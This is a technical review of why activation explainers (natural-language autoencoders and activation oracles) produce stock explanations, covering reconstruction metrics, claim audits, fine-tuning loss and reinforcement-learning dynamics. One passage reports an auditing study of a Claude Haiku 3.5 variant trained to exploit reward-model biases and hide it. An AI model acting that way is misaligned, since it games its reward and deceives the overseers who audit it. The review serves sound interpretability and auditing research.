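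These FVEs are in the same range as those of real NLAs, which are about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished Claude NLAs. Real NLAs may still work differently from the stock explainer. A warm-started verbalizer writes a different text for each activation, and its FVE may be low because the reconstructor can't yet use the information in the text well. Lek and colleagues' hard-negative test supports this, since warm-started explanations could already separate texts with similar wording, which topic sentences generally couldn't do. The calculation shows only that explanations can reach an FVE of 0.4 while containing very little information about individual activations.

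You can estimate how well stock sentences could score on a particular target model by sorting its activations into K clusters, for example with k-means. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) by the clusters on held-out activations is roughly what K well-chosen messages could achieve. If 100 clusters already gave an FVE of 0.6, a verbalizer that scored 0.65 would gain only 0.05 by writing several hundred tokens instead of choosing one of 100 stock messages.

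### Which parts of an explanation affect reconstruction

Dingeto tested how much individual claims matter to the reconstruction, using the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model picked specific claims from the explanations and replaced each with a false alternative, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. In an invented example, it might change a story's setting from a tavern to a castle. Dingeto then ran the reconstructor on the edited explanation and counted the claim as grounded if the reconstruction score fell by more than a threshold.

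The original explanations had a normalised score of 0.84, which is the floor-corrected cosine similarity from the matching tests. This measure gives higher values than FVE. An FVE of 0.40 corresponds to a cosine of about √0.40 = 0.63, so the ten stock sentences would also score higher on this scale. Of 1,517 claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. The edits seem to have been good, since 99.3% changed only the intended claim. An earlier set of edits often changed too much surrounding text, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded.

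About 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstruction score isn't very sensitive. In a separate control, Dingeto used the reconstructor to look for a topic known to be in the activation and found it only 28% of the time. Repetition could also hide an effect. The NLA explanation of the carrot couplet mentions a rabbit about a dozen times, so changing one mention would leave many others for the reconstructor to use. The audit is good evidence that a high score doesn't confirm any particular claim, but weaker evidence that the claims together contribute nothing.

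Dingeto also changed whole explanations:

| Change to the explanation | Normalised score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

Dingeto concludes that the score depends mainly on the explanation's general meaning. The table shows that meaning matters more than exact wording. But a good paraphrase keeps both the general meaning and the details, and masking the content words removes both, so these results can't separate their effects. The evidence that details matter less comes mainly from the edits to single claims.

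Deleting whole paragraphs shows more clearly where the useful information is. The independent user who generated 40,000 explanations with the Gemma NLA found that removing the first two paragraphs, on the type of document and the surrounding words, barely affected reconstruction. Removing the last paragraph, on the final token, reduced its quality far more. In another independent experiment, an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B trained on only the last paragraph of each teacher description reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained on the full descriptions.

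The last paragraph of an explanation may repeat some of what the first two contain, so the first two aren't necessarily empty. But if they were stock phrases, FVE might hardly change. The final token differs from one activation to the next, and naming it gives the reconstructor a lot of information. An explainer could therefore name that token correctly, write generic claims everywhere else, and still get a good reconstruction.

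Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor to estimate activations from only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that received the activations from 12 consecutive positions scored about 0.8, and its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. This copying is text inversion, not template collapse, because the copied words change with the activation. But it means that most of an acceptable FVE can come from information an auditor could get by reading the transcript.

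Averages also hide differences between tokens. In the Gemma data, activations at whole words were easy to reconstruct, while those at spaces and punctuation marks were hard. Auditors often read explanations at the hard tokens, like the line break in the couplet, so it's worth reporting FVE separately for each type of token.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that better reconstruction wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because the score tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes what the activation does. In their example, the first part of an explanation is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

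An auditor wants to know the second part, but the reconstructor may need only the first. If so, deleting the second part wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

Earlier research found a feature for "Texas" in Claude Haiku 3.5 when the model was working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This intervention could have failed if the researchers had been wrong about what the feature did. A reconstruction test does not include such an intervention, and a reconstructor that only needed to recover "Texas" could do equally well with "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State".

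Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the reconstructor responds to whether claims are true. When they deleted claims from explanations, removing true ones hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text hurt more than removing unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that closeness to the source text would explain the same order, since true claims are on average the closest. The experiment also didn't test claims about what the model was thinking or planning, since all the deleted claims purported to describe the text.

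The steering experiments are harder to dismiss. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to give even numbers when its system prompt rewarded them, although the user had asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalized, then steered the model with the resulting change in the reconstruction, and it gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation to the choice, but point out that the activation could represent a belief, a task instruction or a tendency towards certain answers. Even so, changing the meaning of "rewarded" changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction, so the word did more than identify the activation.

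This argument suggests where stock claims could persist, though it bears only indirectly on template collapse, since an explanation that identifies its activation hasn't collapsed as a whole. If a claim about the model's intentions adds nothing to reconstruction, the score doesn't reward making it specific. Šekrst and Geld suggest a check that would also help here, which works by editing the claim and running both versions through the reconstructor. If the output barely changes, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does change, you can steer the target model with the difference between the two outputs and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.

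### Evidence that the explanations are informative

None of this shows that real explanations are generic, and there is good evidence that many aren't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers, such as identifying traits of the user. Scores on these tasks rose with FVE during training, although some gains were small. FVE may therefore be useful for tracking progress within a single training run, even if it's a poor guide to whether any particular claim is accurate.

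The auditing experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. It had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it would add chocolate to a recipe to get a higher score from reward models. An auditing agent that could talk to the model and read NLA explanations found that reward-model biases were the root cause of such behavior, without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show one of its quirks and then found an explanation that linked the quirk to known reward-model biases.

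This shows that the explanations were useful, but it's weaker evidence that they were specific to their activations. The root cause was the same in every conversation, so an NLA that mentioned reward-model biases everywhere would also have given the agent the answer. The NLA started as a copy of the model under audit, so it may already have contained information about the biases. But the mentions appeared most often at one token just before the assistant's reply, which suggests they depended partly on the activation. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a better test. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual quirks.

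Tests in which the right answer varies from case to case are more informative about collapse. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B predict an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. They gave it either the document or NLA explanations of its own activations on that document. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried. A single stock explanation couldn't have produced this result. Topic-level explanations might have contributed, since a blog post about homework probably has a young author, but the topic was also available in the document.

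A general explanation can also be the best one available. Dingeto took 316 false claims whose correct value was a single token and looked for that value in the activation. At the layer the NLA reads, a trained probe ranked it among its top 50 candidates only 4.7% of the time. Applying the target model's own output layer to the activation found it in 0.6% of cases there and in 10.1% at a layer near the end of the model. The NLA had got all of these cases wrong, so they may be harder than average, and a more powerful probe might find more of the values. But if the activation contains the topic and not the name, a verbalizer that supplies a name is guessing, and a general explanation such as "a medical text" is better than one that names the wrong hospital.

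## How supervised fine-tuning teaches stock explanations

An explainer can learn stock explanations before anyone scores what it writes. Activation oracles learn by supervised fine-tuning, and NLAs start with it, so both learn to imitate a teacher, usually another language model that has seen the text. An explainer that gets little information from the activation can still learn which phrases its teacher uses most, and those phrases will often be right.

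### What the training loss rewards

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers on the results of other interpretability methods, using the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning. For an activation h and a teacher's description z, this cross-entropy loss is

L = −E[ log q(z | h) ]

where q(z | h) is the probability that the explainer would write z after receiving h. Training lowers the loss by making the teacher's words more probable.

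Now suppose the explainer can read only part of the information in h, and call that part r. It might recognize a hospital story, for example, but not whether the story is about a surgeon or a nurse. It then has to give the same probabilities for every hospital story, and the loss is lowest when these match the teacher's average over all of them. The lowest loss it can reach is

H(z | r) = H(z | h) + I(h; z | r)

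The first term on the right is the variety in the teacher's wording that nobody could predict from the activation. The second is the information that the explainer misses.

The loss penalizes an explainer for failing to read the activation, but this penalty can be a tiny part of the total. If descriptions average 150 tokens with a loss of 1.4 nats per token, the total is 210 nats. Learning to pick the right one of forty equally likely details would reduce that by log 40 = 3.7 nats, less than 2%. Most early progress will come from learning format, grammar and common phrases. Bauer and colleagues warn that an oracle's loss can fall without the oracle becoming more capable, especially when its task is to predict nearby tokens, because it may only be fitting surface statistics.

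### How a common label becomes the only answer

In a constructed dataset, 60% of the labels are one generic phrase, "A passage building towards an important word". The other 40% are spread evenly over forty specific descriptions, so each has a share of 1%. An explainer that reads nothing from the activation gets its lowest loss by learning exactly these shares. What it prints then depends on how you choose words from its probabilities:

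| Decoding | Generic phrase | Matches the teacher's label |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 60% | 36.4% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 98.9% | 59.4% |
| Greedy (always the most probable label) | 100% | 60% |

Greedy decoding gives the best accuracy but the worst collapse. A trainer who measured only agreement with the teacher would choose it and see 60% accuracy, even though the explainer was not using the activations at all.

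An explainer can extract information from an activation and still give a stock explanation. Suppose an activation makes the correct specific description 20 times as likely relative to every other label. The description's probability rises from 1% to 17%, but the generic phrase only falls from 60% to 50%, so greedy decoding still outputs the generic phrase. The specific description would have to become more than 60 times as likely relative to the other labels to change the output. This is one reason to look at an explainer's probabilities as well as its answers, as with the oracles that always said "No" but gave "Yes" a higher score when it was correct.

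Fixed wording also makes stock phrases more likely. For example, the teacher might describe one activation with the specific fact 90% of the time, split evenly among thirty wordings, and with the generic phrase 10% of the time, always in the same words. Each specific wording then has a probability of 3%, so the generic phrase is the most probable single description.

### Ignoring an activation that contains the answer

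A related failure, posterior collapse, affects variational autoencoders for text. In these models, an encoder compresses a sentence into a vector, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the sentence from it. The decoder also receives the earlier words of the sentence, and a powerful decoder can often predict the next word from those alone. Because the loss penalizes information in the vector, training can end with the decoder ignoring the vector, which no longer contains any information about the sentence.

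An explainer can take a similar shortcut because, during training, it predicts each word of the teacher's description from both the activation and the teacher's earlier words. Once the description has mentioned a surgeon, "operating tool" is easy to predict without the activation. When the explainer later writes on its own, it may guess the first detail and then add others that fit it. But cross-entropy doesn't penalize using the activation, so ignoring useful information in it is never optimal. An explainer that still ignores it may need more training, or the activation signal it receives may be too weak.

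In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe sparse-autoencoder features from their directions alone. When they injected the directions at a twentieth of the usual strength, agreement with the reference labels fell from 52% to 19%. They don't report whether the model fell back on stock labels at the lower strength.

Bersia and Gaintseva found the closest known case of an explainer ignoring its input, in which oracles missed secret words. They trained every oracle on the same questions and answers, so reporting a word that was present in all of an oracle's activations would not have lowered its loss.

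### Loss of diversity is a different problem

Findings on ordinary language models differ on whether supervised fine-tuning reduces the variety of their output. *SED-SFT* (2026) argues that cross-entropy causes mode collapse by pushing a model towards the single answer it sees for each prompt. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the stage at which variety falls depends on the data. Reasoning models that learned from a narrow set of another model's reasoning lost more variety during supervised fine-tuning, while ordinary instruction-following models lost more during later preference training.

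*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about plain supervised fine-tuning, which moved the diversity of model outputs towards that of the training data, whether it had started too low or too high. This held across four models, three surveys and a dataset of computer programs. Diversity was measured by dividing the chance that two independent draws from the model are the same by the chance that two from the training data are the same. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as its data, and a higher ratio means mode collapse.

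These results may be compatible, since a narrow dataset would produce narrow output under either account. But you can't tell from either kind of result whether explanations depend on the activation. In the constructed dataset, an explainer that doesn't use the activation at all has a ratio of exactly 1 when you sample at temperature 1, so its explanations are as varied as the teacher's but convey no information about the activation. Greedy decoding raises the ratio to about 2.7, which adds mode collapse to the template collapse.

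### How the teacher sets the template

Since the explainer learns the teacher's average, the teacher's prompt matters a great deal. To warm-start their NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude to name the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They suggested types of feature, such as genre, tone and unfinished syntax, and allowed words such as "often" and "typically" where the model would be uncertain. The last feature had to describe the very end of the text.

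That layout survives reinforcement learning, as in the explanation of the carrot couplet. Bazzani and Mossing asked their teacher for only two or three features, and after 500 iterations of reinforcement learning their published examples have three paragraphs, the last of which still opens with "Final token". The verbalizer's prompt may contribute too, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ask for four or five snippets in their fixed prompt. That prompt doesn't mention the final token, so that part must come from the teacher. The KL penalty also helps to preserve the layout.

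The prompt encourages stock content as well as a stock layout. The texts break off at random points, so a statement that more text must follow is nearly always true. In one published example, a passage on Korean history ends partway through a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude wrote that the name "Joseon" must be completed, which is specific to that passage. An explainer that couldn't read the name could still write that an unfinished phrase needs completing, and this would be true of most of its training texts.

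The same description gives the date of some arrests, 15 November 1519. Claude had read the whole passage, but the verbalizer receives only one activation from the end of it, which may well lack the date. If the date is missing, training can only teach the verbalizer that descriptions of this kind often include one, so it is likely to make one up. If the teacher had written "a dated historical event", the verbalizer would have learned that phrase instead. Missing information can therefore lead to confabulation or to a stock phrase, depending on how the teacher writes.

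Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness", because it asks Claude to imagine another model's processing rather than just summarize the text. They expect this to introduce unknown biases. To limit these biases, they used mostly ordinary documents, which have no assistant whose thoughts Claude might try to guess, but they didn't study the effect carefully.

### Training on deliberately false descriptions

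Independent researchers tested how much the teacher's accuracy matters by training two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One learned from ordinary descriptions. For the other, they told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write related nonsense. For example, one text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art and ended with the word "wheat". Claude claimed the art came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages, but it quoted the last word correctly, as it did for nearly every text.

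| | Ordinary descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer loss after the warm start | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counts as plausible here if a judge model rated it true of the text. Claims that were nearly right received partial credit.

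The verbalizer's loss hardly differed between the two runs, so it would not have revealed on its own that almost every claim was false. This surprised the researchers, who don't have an explanation. Claude's invented claims may have depended on the text regularly enough that a verbalizer that could detect the topic could predict them about as well as true ones. The reconstructor did much worse on the false descriptions at first, but reinforcement learning almost closed the gap.

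The false explanations had not collapsed completely, because text must vary with the activation to reach an FVE of 0.68. They usually had the right last word and roughly the right theme, and the reconstructor may have needed little else. The experiment shows that a verbalizer can adopt its teacher's way of describing texts, even a misleading one, and largely keep it through reinforcement learning. A teacher's vague habits might persist in the same way, but this is an inference. In a related test, reinforcement learning soon removed a stock sentence about Carthage. The experiment also used only one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents.

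### Oracles that ignored the question

Too much training on one task can also produce a stock type of answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles in two stages to compare them with oracles built from NLAs. In the first stage, the model received an activation and had to reproduce between 1 and 50 tokens of the preceding text. In the second, it learned to answer questions using the LatentQA data. They varied the first stage from 16,000 to 3 million examples.

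On the CoT Hints evaluation, the oracles with 2 million and 3 million examples ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the second stage had failed to override the habit from the first. The output still depended on the activation, so this isn't template collapse. The regression was also limited, since oracles trained this way were otherwise often competitive with those built from NLAs. They were also cheaper to train.

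Mixing the tasks may help prevent this. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles trained on one task at a time forgot the tasks missing from the current stage, and recommend that at least 10% of the data at every stage come from other tasks. However, training mostly on token prediction and then mostly on conversation, with 10% of the other kind in each stage, did not meaningfully improve on their usual mix.

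More recent oracles still get much of their training from nearby text. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a training mix of 37.5% predicting surrounding text from web documents, 37.5% answering questions about the user, 20% predicting the target model's response, and 5% predicting the next step in its reasoning.

### Solvable and targeted questions

The best-tested remedy is to change the oracle's training questions. Bauer and colleagues suspect that LatentQA encourages vague answers. Its questions ask about details of complicated prompts, and activations often may not contain those details in a usable form. An oracle that can't find the answer learns to guess or to answer in generalities. The questions also concern instructions given to the target model rather than the model's own reasoning.

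In Bauer and colleagues' replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives a stretch of the target's reasoning, splits it in two, and writes a question about the second part that the oracle has to answer from activations in the first. Claude is instructed to choose a question that could plausibly be answered from the first part's activations, which the paper calls solvability, but that is hard to answer from its text, so that text inversion isn't enough, which it calls targetedness.

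They measured the effect with AObench, their set of eleven tests. In some, the right answer differs from case to case, such as finding a secret word, predicting the numbers in a sum, or naming the answer that the target would give if interrupted. Others test whether the oracle recognizes the subject of a problem, notices missing information, or predicts that the target is about to change course. AObench also includes the same-token test and a judge's rating of how specific the answers are. The overall score is 0 for chance:

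| Training recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Web text replaced with the target's own reasoning | 0.274 |
| LatentQA replaced with the new questions | 0.310 |
| Both, plus several layers and a stronger injection | 0.435 |

Every run used 50 million tokens, and the first three rows are averages over three random seeds. The new questions alone account for about a third of the total improvement. The two data changes overlap because the new questions also come from the target's own reasoning.

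Specificity improved mainly because of the new questions and the additional layers. The evidence on layers is less consistent, because Bauer and colleagues report in their conference abstract that using several layers lowered the training loss without substantially improving evaluation results. Invented details at first became more common with the new questions, and Bauer and colleagues attribute this increase to the oracle making more specific claims.

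A higher AObench score is only indirect evidence of less template collapse. Stock answers should do badly on several tests, such as number prediction and the same-token test. But the overall score also includes tests that depend mainly on following instructions or on what the activations contain. None of the eleven tests measures whether a reader can match answers to closely related activations. Bauer and colleagues also warn that their judge models are noisy.

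### More data, balanced answers and filtered labels

More examples help too. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which trains one model to explain another's activations, reports consistent improvement as the number of question–answer pairs rose from 200,000 to 951,000. Meng and colleagues raised agreement with the reference labels from 36% to 52% by using 48,000 labels instead of 1,500. Extra data can help an explainer extract more information from the activation, but it can't remove a stock phrase that the teacher uses for everything.

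Learning an average isn't always harmful. Meng and colleagues trained on machine-written feature labels, which are often unreliable, and so did Li, Guo and colleagues. Li, Guo and colleagues found that their explainers predicted where features would activate slightly better than the labels used to train them (scores of about 45 against 43). They attribute this to noise in the labels. Training on many examples partly cancels out the teacher's random mistakes, but not a habit that affects every label.

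Another option is to balance the answers so that no default is right most of the time. Li, Guo and colleagues asked models to predict whether removing a hint from a question would change the target's answer. To keep the task from being trivial, they built training data with roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers. Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Training raised its score on this task from 44 to 87 out of 100. They didn't try unbalanced data, so balancing may account for only part of the increase.

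Trainers can also remove generic labels. This might be necessary even when experts write the labels, since "plural nouns" was used 101 times in the feature labels that McCann studied. Meng and colleagues had a judge model score each label on its specificity, how well the examples supported it, and whether the examples had a coherent pattern. They kept only labels that scored well enough, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of this filter.

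Filtering the generic phrase out of the constructed dataset would leave each of the forty specific descriptions with a share of 2.5%. Even slight evidence from the activation would then make the right description the most probable, whereas with the generic phrase present, the evidence had to favor it by a factor of more than 60. But an explainer that gets no information from the activation would print a specific description that is wrong 97.5% of the time. It would be safer to remove generic labels only where a probe or similar test shows that the activation contains the detail, and to keep accurate general labels elsewhere.

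### Remedies that remain proposals

Nobody seems to have tested whether training on several teacher descriptions per activation would reduce stock explanations. In principle, details that appear in all the descriptions would become more probable, while accidental choices of wording would average out. With several descriptions, a trainer could also check the teacher before training by testing whether a reader can match two descriptions of the same text when descriptions of similar texts are mixed in. If the teacher's descriptions fail this test, an explainer trained on them will probably fail too.

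Bauer and colleagues propose a version of this for oracles, in which the questions are about topics that recur across many NLA explanations of one activation. Their experiments with repeated sampling give some reason to think this would help. An oracle named a secret word correctly 46.6% of the time, but 94.3% of the time when at least eight of ten samples agreed, which happened in only 19.4% of cases. However, selecting for agreement would also favour content templates, so a trainer would need to exclude topics that are just as common in explanations of unrelated activations.

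A more direct proposal is to show the teacher two similar texts and ask for descriptions that capture the difference. The teacher could then no longer write "hospital story" for both the surgeon and the nurse. Each description would have to make sense on its own, because the explainer receives only one activation and has no access to the other text. The difference would also have to be present in the activations. Otherwise the explainer would again learn to guess, this time between "surgeon" and "nurse".

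## How reinforcement learning removes or entrenches stock explanations

Reinforcement learning scores the explanation itself rather than its similarity to a teacher's, so it can remove stock phrases that the warm start introduced. But this only works if the explainer sometimes writes more specific explanations during training and these earn enough extra reward to outweigh the KL penalty.

### What the KL penalty preserves

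Suppose training maximizes the average reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, such as the warm-started verbalizer. The best possible explainer then writes explanation z with probability

π*(z | h) = π_ref(z | h) · exp( r(h, z) / β ) / Z(h)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability of writing z for the same activation, and Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means a stronger penalty. Z(h) cancels in the ratio of two explanations' probabilities for the same activation, so training multiplies their odds under the reference model by exp(reward difference / β).

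In a constructed example, the reference writes a generic text 90% of the time and a specific one 10% of the time, and the specific text earns 0.1 more reward:

| β | Odds of the specific text multiplied by | Its final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 0.94 |

The specific text has a higher reward in every row, but at β = 0.1 the ideal explainer still writes the generic text more than three times as often. The specific text becomes the more likely of the two only when its extra reward exceeds β ln 9, or about 2.2β.

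If the two texts earn the same reward, the specific one stays at 10% whatever the penalty weight β, because the reward doesn't favour it. An NLA could produce such a tie if its reconstructor hadn't yet learned to distinguish "surgeon" from "nurse" and returned the same vector for both. The stock phrase from the warm start would then remain more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply a logarithmic transformation to the reward, so that equal proportional reductions in error earn equal reward. Cutting the error from 0.10 to 0.09 earns as much as cutting it from 0.30 to 0.27, which gives small improvements late in training more weight against the penalty. In informal experiments, removing the transformation slowed training but produced much better-written explanations at the same FVE.

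### How a group of samples produces an update

The formula describes the end point of ideal training. A real run gets there, if at all, by comparing samples. In GRPO, the size and direction of the update for each explanation depend on its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose three explanations earn −0.60 and the fourth earns −0.50. The mean is −0.575 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the first three have an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth has +1.73. If all four earn −0.60, every advantage is zero, so the group provides no task gradient to push the explainer towards a higher reward. Only the KL penalty remains, and it pulls the explainer back towards the reference. This pull is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical.

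A stock phrase can therefore persist just because it is common. Suppose all the generic explanations of an activation earn one reward and all the specific ones earn a higher one. A group is only useful if it contains both kinds:

| Chance that a sample is specific | Useful groups of 4 | Useful groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Training strongly reinforces a rare specific explanation when one is sampled. A single better sample in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87. Larger groups should therefore help reduce stock phrases, as should a warm start that leaves some probability for alternatives.

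Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences in reward. Three rewards of −0.6000 and one of −0.5999 give the same advantages as the example above, although the difference is a thousand times smaller. Wang and colleagues prove that if rewards are noisy, the minimum error in a GRPO update grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. An NLA's reward has little random noise, because the reconstructor always returns the same vector for the same text. But four versions of "an important word comes next" will rarely get exactly the same score, so the update may favour whichever wording happens to score slightly higher. Because of the rescaling, a β from a real GRPO run also can't be looked up directly in the first table.

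### Low reward variance in agents

Wang and colleagues base their explanation of template collapse in agents on these low-variance groups. If all of an agent's attempts at a task earn about the same reward, the task gradient is weak. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which don't depend on the reward, then dominate the update. For a prompt x, they prove that

‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R | x) · √E‖s‖²

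where g_task is the average task gradient, R is the reward, and s is the gradient of an attempt's log-probability. With no variance in the reward, there is no task gradient.

To check this, they sorted training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The task gradient was larger in each higher-variance group, while the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed flat. Their account of the lowest-variance group is inconsistent. They describe its task gradient as nearly vanishing in the main text but as substantial and almost free of useful signal in a figure caption, though either would be bad for learning.

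Even a partial drift towards stock output reduces the information a model's outputs carry about its inputs. If a fraction α of the outputs comes from a distribution that ignores the input, the mutual information between input and output provably falls to at most (1 − α) of its earlier value. The same bound applies to explainers, so an NLA that replaced 30% of its explanations with randomly chosen stock ones would lose at least 30% of the information its explanations carry about the activation.

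The most direct evidence for the role of variance comes from an experiment on box-pushing puzzles. At each step, they divided the prompts into quarters by reward variance, and they trained four agents that each used only one quarter:

| Prompts used for training | Reward variance | Success rate | Input-dependence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 |
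| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest variance | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 |

The paper describes both trends as steady declines, although the success rate is slightly higher in the last row than in the third. The main difference is between the top two rows and the bottom two. Variance may not be the only reason for this difference. An agent that always fails a puzzle gets the same low reward every time, so selecting prompts by variance also selects them by difficulty.

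It's less clear that the KL penalty causes the loss of input dependence. The penalty compares the model with the reference on the same input, so if the reference's output depends on the input, the penalty should help preserve that dependence. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this in an appendix, showing that a model that stays close to its reference keeps nearly the same mutual information. The bound is too loose to give useful numbers for language models, but it suggests that a strong KL penalty would keep an NLA's specificity near that of its warm start, which is a different problem from driving specificity to zero. A reference that can't read activations, which is probably true of an untuned base model, would preserve much less. An entropy bonus is a more plausible cause, because a model can earn it by varying its wording at random.

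### Filtering out uninformative prompts

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose skipping prompts whose rewards hardly vary. At each step, they rank the prompts by reward variance and keep the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total, usually 90%. For example, if eight prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the total is 10 and the top two account for 9, so only those two contribute to the update. If the variance were spread evenly, the rule would keep all eight.

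With Qwen2.5-3B and PPO, another common reinforcement-learning algorithm, filtering raised the best success rate on the box-pushing puzzles from 12.9% to 28.9%. The average over four tasks rose by 6.9 percentage points, and it increased with every other algorithm, model and input type tested. Training steps took 26% to 41% less time because each update used fewer prompts.

With filtering, the reasoning also depended more on the input. In a separate comparison on the same puzzles, retrieval accuracy at the best checkpoint was 0.54 without filtering and 0.84 with it. When the number of prompts kept was fixed, accuracy was 0.89 using the prompts with the highest variance and 0.47 using those with the lowest.

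Selecting individual attempts worked less well than selecting whole prompts. Keeping every prompt but using only its best and worst attempts raised the success rate from 12.9% to 16.8%, but lowered a score of how much the reasoning depended on the input from 0.83 to 0.20. An agent can evidently get better at its task while its reasoning becomes more generic. Selecting whole prompts raised the success rate to 23.6% and the input-dependence score to 1.80.

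Filtering sometimes hurt performance, lowering GRPO's success rate on a game about crossing a frozen lake by 3 points in one comparison and 5 in another. In the second case, all the prompts had similar variance, so the filter was discarding them almost at random. Wang and colleagues recommend checking for this before training by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean. The ratio was 0.33 in that case and above 1.1 in two settings where filtering helped. Filtering also lost its advantage when the researchers made 80% to 100% of the agent's moves random, because the differences in reward then came mostly from luck.

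All of these experiments used agents, and nobody seems to have tried the filter on an explainer. The measurement would take almost no extra compute for an NLA, since GRPO already samples several explanations per activation. However, the filter can't make a verbalizer write something it never samples. It would also tend to skip activations that always get the same stock explanation, which are the ones whose explanations most need to change. Drawing more samples for those activations might work better, though this is also untested.

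### Disagreements about the cause of mode collapse

A larger body of research covers why language models lose variety during preference training and reinforcement learning. It helps explain when training keeps or removes a model's existing preferences, although variety is not the same as dependence on the input.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that the objective causes mode collapse, whatever algorithm optimizes it. At the KL optimum above, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability when β is low, and answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. The paper's remedy raises the reward of good answers that are unlikely under the reference model, until all good answers are equally probable. In the constructed example, if the two texts earned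 equal rewards and β were 0.1, the specific one would need a bonus of 0.22 to become as probable as the other. But the method would give an unusual stock phrase the same kind of bonus, so on its own it would make explanations more varied without making them more specific.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every output the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as collapse. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward output by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so the other output is still possible but will almost never be sampled.

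Researchers also disagree about the type of penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) criticizes the usual "reverse" KL divergence as mode-seeking, meaning it favours concentrating on a few answers, and argues for trying other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues find that switching to the "forward" version isn't enough, because under common settings its optimum is also concentrated.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to maximizing average reward and see the KL penalty as only a counterweight. In their analysis, the push behind an outcome is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two good explanations each earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 50% and 10%, while a bad one earns 0 and has the remaining 40%. The average reward is 0.6,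 so both good explanations have an advantage of 0.4. The push is 0.20 for the common one and 0.04 for the rare one, so the gap between them widens even though they are equally good. This happens only when there is a worse alternative, because every advantage would be zero if all outcomes earned the same reward.

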